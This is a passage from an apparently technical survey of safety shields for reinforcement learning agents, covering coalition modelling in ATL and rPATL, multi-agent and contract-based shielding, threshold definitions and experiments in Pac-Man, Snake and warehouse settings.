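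In basic ATL, strategies may depend on the entire history, but Alur and colleagues note that the coalition loses nothing if its moves depend only on the current state. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche report the same for turn-based stochastic games and properties without a step limit, where the best strategies don't need random choices either. With a step limit, strategies may need some memory, as in an MDP. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) limits the memory of a coalition's strategies in a probabilistic version of ATL, and states that the checking problem is undecidable if memory is unlimited.

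### Players with goals of their own

All these formulas treat the outsiders as if they might do anything. Real drivers have goals, and avoiding a collision is usually one of them. The version of PRISM-games by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues therefore also accepts formulas for two coalitions with separate goals, such as

⟨⟨robot1 : robot2⟩⟩max≥2(P[F goal1] + P[¬crash U≤10 goal2])

The first robot's objective is to reach its goal, and the second's is to reach its own goal within ten steps without crashing. The formula is true if the robots have strategies that form a Nash equilibrium and the probabilities of meeting the two objectives add up to at least 2. Each probability is at most 1, so both must equal 1. In a Nash equilibrium, neither robot can improve its own result by changing only its own strategy. There may be several equilibria, and the software looks for one with the highest sum.

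The equilibrium outcome depends heavily on the players' goals. In one example, two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy to send one message. If both send at once, each message gets through only with probability q. If each user only wants its message to arrive, one waits for the other and both succeed with probability 1. If each wants to be among the first to send, both send immediately and each succeeds with probability q.

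These formulas have two drawbacks as safety requirements. First, the threshold applies to the sum of the two probabilities, so a limit of 1.9 allows one robot to succeed with certainty and the other with probability 0.9. Second, the probabilities hold only while both sides follow their equilibrium strategies. A driver who misjudges the situation, or who cares about something the model leaves out, may act differently, and the formula then no longer gives the robot any guarantee. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥0.95[G ¬unsafe] would still hold at the icy junction, because it doesn't depend on what the driver wants.

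## Should the other players be modelled as helpers, opponents or chance?

A driver who meets the parcel robot can be modelled as a member of its coalition, as an outsider who may do anything, or as acting randomly with known probabilities. This choice can determine whether the robot satisfies a given requirement.

### One junction, three answers

Suppose the robot reaches a junction where it has no room to wait. It can take a detour, with a 0.05 risk of a collision, or cross in front of a van. Crossing carries a risk of 0.01 if the driver yields and 0.4 if the driver advances. The robot must stay safe with probability at least 0.96.

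If the driver is in the coalition, the best joint strategy is for the robot to cross and the driver to yield, so ⟨⟨robot, driver⟩⟩Pmax=?[G ¬unsafe] is 0.99. If the driver is outside it, crossing guarantees only 0.6 and the robot does better to take the detour, which gives 0.95. If the driver yields at random 95% of the time, the junction is an MDP, and crossing gives

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.9705

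| Model of the driver | Robot's best choice | Computed probability of safety | Is 0.96 met? | True probability if the driver always advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | cross | 0.99 | yes | 0.6 |
| Opponent | detour | 0.95 | no | 0.95 |
| Chance, yields 95% of the time | cross | 0.9705 | yes | 0.6 |

Under the chance model, the result depends on the yielding rate y. Crossing and the detour are equally safe when

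0.99y + 0.6(1 − y) = 0.95

which gives y = 0.35/0.39, or about 0.897. If drivers yield less often than that, crossing is no longer the safer choice. Meeting the requirement by crossing takes a rate of at least 0.36/0.39, or about 0.923. Between the two rates, the robot should cross, but it still fails the requirement.

### What each model takes for granted

The opponent model gives the strongest guarantee, since the 0.95 probability of staying safe holds whatever drivers do, and it needs no data on them. But neither of the robot's actions reaches the required 0.96, so a shield that enforced the requirement against every possible driver would block both. The model can also lead the robot to choose the riskier action. If drivers yield 95% of the time, the detour carries a risk of 0.05, compared with 0.0295 for crossing.

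Modelling other drivers as chance requires data on how often they yield. If 95 of 100 observed drivers yield, then with 95% confidence the true rate is at least about 0.898, so the probability of safety is at least 0.950, which is too low to meet the threshold. If 950 of 1,000 yield, the lower bound on the rate rises to about 0.937 and the bound on safety to 0.965, which is enough. Both calculations assume that encounters are independent and that future drivers will behave like those observed. If the rate falls to 80%, the probability of crossing safely is 0.912, but a model that still assumes 95% gives 0.9705.

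The robot itself may cause such a shift. Drivers might yield to an unfamiliar machine and stop yielding once they are used to it. Agents that learn side by side have the same effect on each other, because each one's environment keeps changing as the others learn (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*). A program that doesn't learn, such as the Pac-Man ghosts that Jansen and colleagues model from observed behaviour, is a better candidate for the chance model.

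Modelling the van driver as a helper assumes that the driver will follow the joint strategy, but a stranger has not agreed to do so. The assumption is more reasonable for a second robot whose software the same designer controls. A single model can also combine all three treatments, with the designer's robots inside the coalition, strangers outside it and ice modelled as chance.

The modeller can also compromise between opponent and chance by letting the driver choose any yielding rate from 0.93 upwards and computing the worst case. Crossing is then safe with probability at least 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.93 = 0.9627, so the requirement is met. The modeller needs evidence only that the rate is at least 0.93.

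### An opponent with limits

Alshiekh and colleagues also limit the opponent, but without probabilities. They derive their shield from a safety game in which the environment plays against the agent. The game uses a coarse model, called an abstraction, that lists what the environment can do after each action. In each round, the environment picks an observation, then the agent's side picks an action. Each game state combines the current state of the safety automaton with that of the abstraction.

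The algorithm solves this game the way a model checker checks an ATL formula whose coalition contains only the agent. The shield permits an action if, whatever the environment does next, the agent can still enforce safety from the resulting state.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and consumers draw between 0 and 1. As in the earlier water-tank example, the valve must keep its position after each change, here for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The shield keeps the valve shut when the level is above 93 litres. At 94, the next whole litre, opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again, which would fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank within three seconds.

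The limits on the environment determine how much freedom the agent has. If the modeller allowed for an inflow of 3 litres per second, the valve would have to stay shut above 90 litres instead of 93. If consumers could draw any amount at once, they could empty the tank and no shield would exist. In another experiment, a robot shares a 15 × 9 grid with an agent that circles the centre. The abstraction describes this environment precisely, so the shield doesn't have to allow for arbitrary movements by the other agent.

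The shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, so the shield then permits every action. At the junction, an abstraction might assume that no driver runs a red light. The robot could then cross whenever the van has a red light, but it would lose the shield's protection if a driver ran the light. The designer therefore needs a separate way to detect broken assumptions and a fallback, such as stopping.

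Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only when necessary. For every blocked action, there is a random environment consistent with the abstraction in which the action would leave some probability of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. So if the designer accepts no risk, it makes no difference whether an opponent chooses the dangerous move or chance produces it one time in a million. The choice between the two models matters once the requirement allows some risk, as it does at the junction.

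### One shield for the whole team

A coalition formula treats its members as a single decision maker that sees the whole state. Robots that learn separately usually see only their own surroundings, and each picks its own action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem this can cause with an example of two agents that have two actions each. Translated to the parcel robot setting, two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each can go or wait. They collide only if both go.

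| | Second robot waits | Second robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| First robot waits | safe | safe |
| First robot goes | safe | collision |

The coalition has three safe joint actions. But if each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to wait and neither ever gets through. Treating a teammate as an opponent rules out the two useful joint actions as well as the dangerous one.

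One solution is to give the team a single shield that monitors all the agents. In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues described theirs as the first safety-constrained method for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their central shield checks each joint action before the agents carry it out, and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. For example, if one robot tries to move into a cell where another is staying put, the shield changes only the first robot's action, so that it stays where it is.

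The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. On their four grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents. They therefore also built factored shields, each of which covers one region of the map. An agent can cross into another region only if the shields for both regions allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. The table gives the average number of steps two agents needed to reach their targets after training with the same learning algorithm.

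| Map | Shortest possible | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

Only the unshielded agents collided. Raising the collision penalty instead of shielding did not reliably prevent collisions between agents that learned without any information about each other, and on the MIT and SUNY maps these agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

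Factored shields also worked for four agents in two navigation tasks. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, while the shielded agents had none. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones despite their collisions.

On all four maps, the agents were slower with factored shields than with a central one. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain how borders can cause such delays. Suppose one robot is about to leave a cell across a border and a second robot is due to move into that cell. The shield for the cell's region has no information about whether the neighbouring shield will let the first robot in, so it has to make the second robot wait, which means that each shield in effect treats its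 neighbour as an opponent.

Xiao and colleagues let shields merge when agents come close and split when they move apart. If all the agents gather, the shields merge into one central shield again, with the same computational problem. Their shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead to keep the computation manageable, so they do not guarantee lasting safety.

Both designs make the agents cooperate by overruling them. The factored version also depends on people to divide up the map sensibly, and its shields need access to the state of every agent in their region. These assumptions are reasonable in a warehouse with one operator, but not at a junction, where a shield cannot control the van's brakes.

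### Choosing the joint plan in advance

El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, choose a joint plan before training and hold the agents to it. Their method accepts limits in PCTL, so it can allow some risk. In their example, three robots collect six flags from rooms that cameras watch, and a robot's run ends when a camera catches it. Some robots may be more valuable than others, so each has its own limit:

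P<0.15[F captured₁] ∧ P<0.3[F captured₂] ∧ P<0.3[F captured₃]

The full game has about 8.2 × 10⁸ states, compared with 1.5 × 10⁴ for a single robot. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore check a smaller abstract game, in which one move might be "go to room A", however many steps that takes. They generate joint policies for this game and use the model checker Storm to find those that meet the limits. For the safety limits, they assume the highest detection probability at each camera. The designer picks one of the safe policies, and a shield blocks any action that departs from it while the robots learn the details.

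With this approach, the robots don't need to agree on a plan, because the designer has already chosen it. The approach also relies on full cooperation, since the robots share a single reward and begin each new abstract move together. Separate limits don't protect the team as a whole, because the three limits above still allow a probability of almost 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.75 that a camera catches at least one robot.

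### Promises in a fixed order

An agent with its own shield needs some assurance about what the other agents will do. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), agents can rely on guarantees that other agents' shields enforce. The paper's first example is a line of cars in which a random process drives the front car and agents control the rest. Each agent sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

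If the other cars are modelled as opponents, no car except the last can have a shield that keeps the right distance to the car ahead. However well a car drives, the car behind might crash into it and bring it to a standstill, after which it could no longer control that distance.

The solution is to start with the last controlled car. It has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without relying on any other car, that it will never hit the car ahead. The next car's shield can assume that guarantee in providing its own, and so on up the line, so no guarantee depends on itself, even indirectly. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, because the guarantees are built into their shields.

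This makes the computation much faster. With two controlled cars behind the front car, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. On a smaller version of the problem, with a maximum distance of 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full problem, a single local shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it worked for all nine controlled cars in a ten-car line.

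They then trained the nine agents one after another, with the sum of the distances between cars as the cost to minimise.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Random actions, with shields | 71,871 |
| Agents trained one after another, with shields | 26,435 |
| Best policy from the algorithm MAPPO, without shields | 16,854 |

The best unshielded policy drove very close to the car ahead, risking a crash. Many other unshielded runs ended with costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties for unsafe states. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shields, because the shielded and unshielded agents also used different learning algorithms.

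The designer has to write the promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". Promises can also forbid behaviour that the original requirement allows. In their second example, a chemical plant has ten connected units that pass material between them. No unit's tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must never run empty. Those two can guarantee this only if their own suppliers don't run empty, so the designers extended the rule to all ten units. The separate shields therefore forbid letting any tank run dry, even when the plant might still satisfy the original requirement.

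### Promises that depend on each other

A fixed order doesn't suit agents that need to rely on each other in both directions. Adalat and colleagues therefore use contracts, in which every agent makes a promise and may assume that all the others keep theirs. An algorithm certifies a contract if it meets two conditions:

1. The promises together imply the team's safety requirement.
2. From the starting state onwards, each agent always has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises.

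Mutual reliance can be harmfully circular, as when each of two robots is careful only because it assumes the other is. The second condition rules this out by checking all the promises together. They must all hold at the start, and if they all hold at one step, they must still hold at the next after any combination of permitted actions. At the doorway, the second robot promises always to wait, so the first can go, and no combination of permitted actions leads to a collision.

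Promises from the other players can make it possible to complete a task that a shield would otherwise block. In one task, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. Until it gets there, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered. If the other two might step off their plates at any time, the runner can never safely enter a door, so a shield that doesn't rely on them keeps it from the goal. If both promise to stay on their plates until the runner has arrived, it can go through.

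Adalat and colleagues searched for contracts in six simulated tasks.

| Task | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Can ordinary separate shields enforce the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Railway routing | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Cooperative foraging | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Connecting routes on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | no |
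| Pressure plates | 2 | 1 | no |

In the warehouse, for example, an unloaded robot must not keep blocking one that carries a requested shelf. Whether it does so can depend on both robots' actions in the same step. If the other robot may take any action, a robot can therefore reach a state where it has no permitted actions.

During training, a selection algorithm tries the certified contracts and favours those under which the team earns more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the safety guarantee holds during the search too. Adalat and colleagues trained three times per setting and report that teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using ordinary separate shields wherever both were available. The results with contracts approached those of a shielded learner that controls the whole team centrally.

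The guarantee requires an abstract model that captures every transition relevant to safety. Each agent must also be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes and the contract in force. Above all, every agent must stick to its permitted actions. If one robot in the pressure-plate task has a fault and leaves its plate, the runner may be trapped behind a closed door.

Neither of the two methods based on promises can handle a requirement that accepts some risk. At the junction, crossing has a 0.01 risk even when the driver yields, so no contract could certify "never collide" for a robot that crosses. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic promises to future work. One simple approach would be to divide the permitted risk among the robots. Suppose four robots may cause a total risk of 0.04. If each has a probability of at most 0.01 of being the first to break its promise,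 whatever permitted actions the others take, the total is at most 0.04. But equal shares can reject a team that meets its limit. If one robot can't get its risk below 0.02 and the other three can keep theirs at 0.005, the total is only 0.035, but the first robot exceeds its share.

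## What does the threshold in a shield limit?

A shield's threshold of 0.05 might limit the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state, the risk of each single action, or an action's risk relative to that of the safest action available. Researchers use the word "threshold" for all three, although each limit allows different behaviour.

### One set of risks under three limits

An action's risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and then acts as safely as possible. Suppose the parcel robot starts its run at a quiet corner, where creeping has a risk of 0.01, driving slowly 0.02 and driving fast 0.10.

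A run-level threshold of 0.05 is the bound in P≤0.05[F unsafe]. It applies to the robot's policy and doesn't forbid any particular action. If the robot drives fast with probability x, creeps otherwise and is as careful as possible afterwards, its total risk is 0.01 + 0.09x, which is within the threshold if x is at most 4/9.

An absolute action-level threshold of 0.05 allows an action only if its own risk is at most 0.05. Under this threshold, the robot may creep or drive slowly but may never drive fast.

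A relative action-level threshold compares each action with the safest one in the same state. Jansen and colleagues allow an action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1, the robot may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may do anything. In between, an action may be up to 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. With δ = 0.05 that means 20 times, so the limit at the corner is 0.2.

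| Threshold of 0.05 | Creep (0.01) | Drive slowly (0.02) | Drive fast (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run level | allowed | allowed | allowed with probability up to 4/9, if the robot otherwise creeps |
| Absolute, for each action | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Relative, δ = 0.05 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Both action-level rules assume that the agent will be careful after the action being evaluated, so a careless agent can exceed the threshold over a whole run.

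Because the relative rule uses a ratio, it is stricter in safe states than in dangerous ones. If some action carries no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every risky action, even one with a risk of one in a million. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, δ = 0.5 allows every action, including one that is certain to cause a collision.

### The same letter with opposite meanings

In their introduction, Jansen and colleagues instead describe a shield that blocks an action if it raises the probability of a violation by more than δ above the lowest possible value. A higher δ would make this shield more permissive, but under their formula it makes the shield stricter. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) repeats both the formula and the conflicting description.

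Other papers also differ in their notation and in what they limit. Pranger and Könighofer use δ for an absolute limit on risk. Pranger and colleagues set limits on an action's safety value, which is 1 minus its risk, and use λ for a relative limit. Könighofer and colleagues use λ for an absolute limit.

Suppose the robot is in a crowd, where creeping has a risk of 0.08, driving slowly 0.12 and driving fast 0.30. The last column shows what each rule allows at a threshold of 0.9.

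| Symbol and source | The shield allows an action if | Stricter when the number is | Allowed in the crowd at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ, formula in Jansen and colleagues | δ × risk ≤ lowest risk | higher | creep |
| δ, description in Jansen and colleagues | risk ≤ lowest risk + δ | lower | all three |
| λ in Könighofer and colleagues | risk ≤ λ | lower | all three |
| δ in Pranger and Könighofer | risk ≤ δ | lower | all three |
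| γ in Pranger and colleagues | safety ≥ γ | higher | creep |
| λ in Pranger and colleagues | safety ≥ λ × highest safety | higher | creep, drive slowly |

Pranger and Könighofer use δ = 0 in one experiment for a shield that accepts no risk, but in the formula of Jansen and colleagues, who include Könighofer, δ = 0 switches the shield off. Anyone who reports a threshold should therefore state the inequality as well as the number.

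### When every action is too risky

In the crowd, an absolute limit of 0.05 blocks all three actions and leaves the robot with no action it can take. The relative rule always allows the safest action, because that action has the lowest risk, and multiplying this risk by a number from 0 to 1 can't make it larger.

Since the shield never blocks the safest action, it doesn't change the minimal risk of any state. Jansen and colleagues can therefore compute the shield for each state separately, without considering what it blocks in other states.

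Shields with an absolute limit usually have a fallback for states where no action meets it. Those of Könighofer and colleagues and of Pranger and Könighofer then allow the safest action available. In the crowd, the robot would creep, at a risk of 0.08. The limit of 0.05 therefore caps the risk only in states where at least one action meets it. A designer who relies on the limit should find out how often the agent reaches states where none does.

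TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025) has students train an agent on a grid with lava pools. The software colours a state yellow if the shield blocks some actions there and orange if only fallback actions remain. In one task, students must choose a threshold and a horizon of under 30 steps so that the shield prevents the agent from reaching its goal. In another, they must choose both so that the shield keeps the agent out of the lava.

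Jansen and colleagues also consider measuring an action's risk more cautiously, by assuming the worst possible choices afterwards. An absolute limit on this measure would hold whatever the agent did later, but it can block too much. In the earlier model with two corners and a lobby, a robot that is careful at the first corner could still take a risk at the second, so "careful" has a worst-case risk of 0.19. A limit of 0.1 would block both it and the riskier option, even though being careful at both corners keeps the total risk at exactly 0.1.

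### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their δ rule in Pac-Man, using a shield with a ten-step lookahead. They first observed the ghosts in small mazes and estimated the probability of each ghost moving in each direction, given the player's approximate position. Then they trained a simple learning agent for 300 episodes, with and without the shield. The agent estimated the value of a move from three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away.

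An episode ended in a win if the player collected every dot and in a loss if a ghost caught it. The player earned 10 points per dot and 500 for a win, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for a loss.

| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −359.6 | 535.3 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −195.6 | 253.9 |
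| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −220.8 | −40.5 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129.3 | 339.9 |

Every episode that the player didn't win ended in an unsafe state, so the win rates also measure how safe whole runs were. The shielded player still got caught in 16% of episodes with one ghost and in practically all of them with four. The shield did delay capture in the four-ghost maze, where the higher score means that the player survived long enough to collect many more dots.

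Besides the short horizon, a shortcut in the computation may have contributed to the failures with three or four ghosts. To save time, the researchers calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if they were independent. In a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, the player could escape either ghost alone by running the other way. Each separate risk can therefore be low even though the player is trapped.

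The results don't show how safety depends on δ, because the paper gives no value of δ for these runs. The unshielded agent was also a weak baseline, since it had only three features and 300 episodes to learn from. Computing the shield on a single processor core took about ten minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest.

The second experiment used a warehouse where a forklift fetches packages while other vehicles move through the same narrow corridors. The researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift delivered all its packages without a collision in 16% of episodes with no shielded crossings, 31% with two and 71% with eight. Shielding further crossings made little difference. A partial shield may therefore provide most of the benefit with much less computation when a place has only a few known dangerous spots.

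### Weakening a shield that blocks progress

A shield that keeps an agent safe can also prevent it from making progress. Jansen and colleagues address this with iterative weakening. When the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ by a small amount ε, which may allow more actions. As soon as the agent makes progress again, δ returns to its former value. The shield has already stored the risk of every action, so changing δ requires no new model checking.

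At the quiet corner, δ = 0.6 allows risks up to 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017, so the robot can only creep. If it gets stuck behind a slow trolley, lowering δ to 0.5 raises the limit to 0.02, which lets the robot drive slowly. Lowering δ when the robot stops making progress requires a definition of progress, such as the number of parcels delivered in the past hour.

The method works badly when the robot can stand still without risk, because the lowest risk is then 0 and every δ above 0 allows only actions with no risk. Lowering δ from 0.6 to 0.1 changes nothing, but lowering it to 0 allows every action, including driving fast. Raising an absolute limit step by step would avoid this jump. Under either rule, the weakened threshold should have a limit, since the agent may be stuck because every way forward is dangerous.

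### Computing the risks while the agent moves

An ordinary shield needs the risk of every action in every state before the agent starts. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute risks while the agent runs, and only for the decisions it could face next. This approach, called online shielding, suits agents that don't have to make a decision at every step. A robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until the next crossing, so the shield can use that time to calculate the risk of each turn there.

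This was tested in a two-player version of the video game Snake, where each snake tries to be first to eat all the apples of its own colour and must not crash into the other or itself. Whenever the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield builds a small MDP of what could happen up to and beyond the next crossing, including every move the other snake might make. If the other snake makes a decision before the agent's snake reaches the crossing, the shield can rule out some of these possibilities and update the risks.

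The computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. In 200 trials for each setting, every computation with a horizon of up to 17 steps took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. With horizons close to 30, the slowest took minutes. The shield has no guaranteed finishing time, so the method requires an agent that can safely wait. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points.

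In the first learning experiment, the shield looked 15 steps ahead and allowed only the safest corridors, which corresponds to δ = 1. The agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, the agent with its shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without a shield.

Further experiments with neural networks tested whether agents learn to be safe under a shield. Some shields gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every action they blocked. One agent earned rewards for cutting off its opponent, which led it into risky situations. After training, each version of this agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with an absolute limit of λ = 0.01.

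| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

When run without a shield, the agents trained with one did worse than the agent trained without one. A shielded agent never experiences the consequences of a blocked action, so it has little reason to avoid that action once the shield is gone. Penalties for blocked actions helped only partly. With the shield on, all four versions performed about equally well and lost only when the other snake finished its apples first. A designer who trains an agent with a shield should therefore keep the shield on after training.

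The threshold also affected the reward. A more cautious agent that focused on apples earned slightly more reward when trained with λ = 0.5 than with λ = 0.01. The stricter shield (λ = 0.01) kept the snake away from apples whenever fetching them carried even a slight risk, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

### Attaching a shield to an rPATL query

Tempest, the program by Pranger and colleagues that computes shields for stochastic games, lets the user write the threshold in front of an rPATL query:

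⟨PreSafety, γ = 0.9⟩ ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩Pmax=?[G≤14 ¬crash]

⟨PostSafety, λ = 0.95⟩ ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩Pmax=?[G≤14 ¬crash]

The keyword selects pre-shielding or post-shielding, and the Greek letter determines whether the threshold is absolute (γ) or relative (λ). By the paper's definition, the shield in the γ example blocks every action whose safety value is below 0.9, so the permitted crash risk is 0.1. The paper's explanation is easy to misread as allowing a crash with probability up to 0.9.

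The choice of coalition affects what the shield blocks. At the icy junction described earlier, the robot can guarantee a safety probability of 0.96 by waiting but only 0.5 by going. With a threshold of γ = 0.95, the shield blocks going. If the modeller adds the driver to the coalition, the values rise to 0.98 for waiting and 0.99 for going, and the same threshold allows both actions.

Pranger and colleagues used λ = 0.9 and a horizon of 14 steps for a warehouse robot that must avoid other robots. When the robot has an action that is certain to be safe, the shield also allows actions with a crash risk of up to 0.1. They measured how long Tempest took to compute shields for models with 5,184 to 186,624 states, but did not measure how often the robot crashed.

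In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released tempestpy, which makes Tempest available in Python, the language most reinforcement learning software uses. The user supplies a model, a query such as Pmin=?[F≤15 unsafe] and a threshold such as 0.05. This threshold is an absolute limit on risk, whereas γ in the original Tempest is a limit on safety.

They tested it in two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In the slippery world with lava described earlier, the agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 1 for falling in. One shield allowed a risk of at most 0.01 per action, and the other at most 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but kept falling in throughout training.

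In the other grid world, the agent had to reach its goal without being caught by an opponent on patrol. The shield used the query ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩Pmin=?[F caught] and a threshold of 0. The opponent followed a fixed route, but the query accounted for anything the model permitted it to do. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, which repeatedly caught the unshielded agent.

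The paper presents these results as graphs, and its text gives no numbers for rewards or violations. It compares the shields only with an unshielded agent under a single penalty, so it doesn't show whether a larger penalty or another safety method would have done as well. The experiments show that the software works on small models, but Tempest has to store every state individually, which rules out large ones.

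## Can a shield keep the risk of a whole run below the threshold?

Suppose the run-level threshold is 0.2 in the model with two corners and a lobby. The robot reaches an unsafe state with probability 0.19 if it takes a risk at one corner, and 0.271 if it takes a risk at both. The shield should therefore let the robot take either risk but not both.

The relative rule with δ can't do this. At both corners, the lowest risk is 0.1 and the risky action has a risk of 0.19, so the rule allows that action if 0.19δ ≤ 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows it at both corners, and the robot can exceed the threshold. With δ = 0.6, the shield blocks it at both corners, and the robot's total risk is 0.1, half of what the threshold permits. No value of δ allows the risky action at exactly one corner, because the risks are the same at both. An absolute limit on the risk of each action fails for the same reason.

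Whether the risk at the second corner is acceptable depends on what the robot did at the first. A shield that ignores the past could allow the risky action at the second corner and never at the first. This would keep the robot within the threshold, but it would also block a policy that takes the risky action only at the first corner. A shield with memory can allow the risky action at the second corner only if the robot avoided it at the first. If the robot never chooses at random, this shield is ideal, because it blocks only the one policy of the four that exceeds the threshold. Heck and colleagues prove that an ideal shield doesn't always exist.

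### Safety and permissiveness

In their definition, a shield receives the history of the run and the probabilities with which the agent proposes to choose its next action, and returns those probabilities either unchanged or changed. The history includes the probabilities of earlier choices, because a robot that was careful at the first corner only because of a coin toss has a different policy from one that is always careful there.

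They want a shield to have two properties:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent proposes, the policy that results from the shield's changes reaches an unsafe state with at most the threshold probability.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's own policy already meets the threshold, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, with a threshold of 0, the shield that allows exactly the actions with no risk has both properties. It can check each action without information about what the agent did before or would have done elsewhere, because a single risky choice would exceed the threshold.

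### Why no shield can always have both

For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a model with five states in which no shield has both properties. In the model for a threshold of 0.5, a lift takes the parcel robot to the first or second floor, each with probability 1/2. On either floor the robot can stop, which is safe, or speed, which always ends in a collision.

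| On the first floor | On the second floor | Risk of the run | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| speed | stop | 0.5 | yes |
| stop | speed | 0.5 | yes |
| speed | speed | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield is both safe and permissive, and take a robot that speeds on both floors.

1. The lift stops at the first floor and the robot proposes to speed. The shield can either change this choice or leave it alone.
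2. If the shield changes it, it also changes the choice of a robot that speeds on the first floor only. That robot has the same history and makes the same proposal. Its policy meets the threshold, so the shield isn't permissive.
3. If the shield leaves the choice alone, the first floor already contributes a risk of 0.5. To be safe, the shield must then change the robot's choice whenever the lift stops at the second floor.
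4. On the second floor, however, a robot that speeds only there has the same history and makes the same proposal. Its policy also meets the threshold, so again the shield isn't permissive.

The threshold limits a probability over all possible runs, but the shield observes only one of them. When the robot is on the first floor, the shield can't determine what it would have done on the second.

The excess can be large even if the threshold is small. Suppose the building has 100 floors, the lift goes to each with probability 0.01, and the threshold is 0.01. The threshold allows a robot to speed on any one floor. A shield that never interferes with robots that speed on only one floor must also let a robot speed on all 100, and that robot is certain to collide.

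### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that sees only one run has to assume something about the others. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have been as safe as possible in every situation that did not arise. It keeps a running total, called the incurred risk. At each step it adds

(probability of the history so far) × (risk of the proposed choice − minimal risk of the state)

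The risk of a choice is again the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the choice if the total is at most the threshold minus the minimal risk of the starting state. In the corner model, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the first corner to decide whether to be careful or risky. The risk of this choice is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.045 and the shield allows it. Now suppose the robot always proposes to be risky at the second corner. The calculation there depends on how the coin landed:

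| At the first corner | Probability of this history | Incurred risk at the second corner | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.5 | 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09 | yes |
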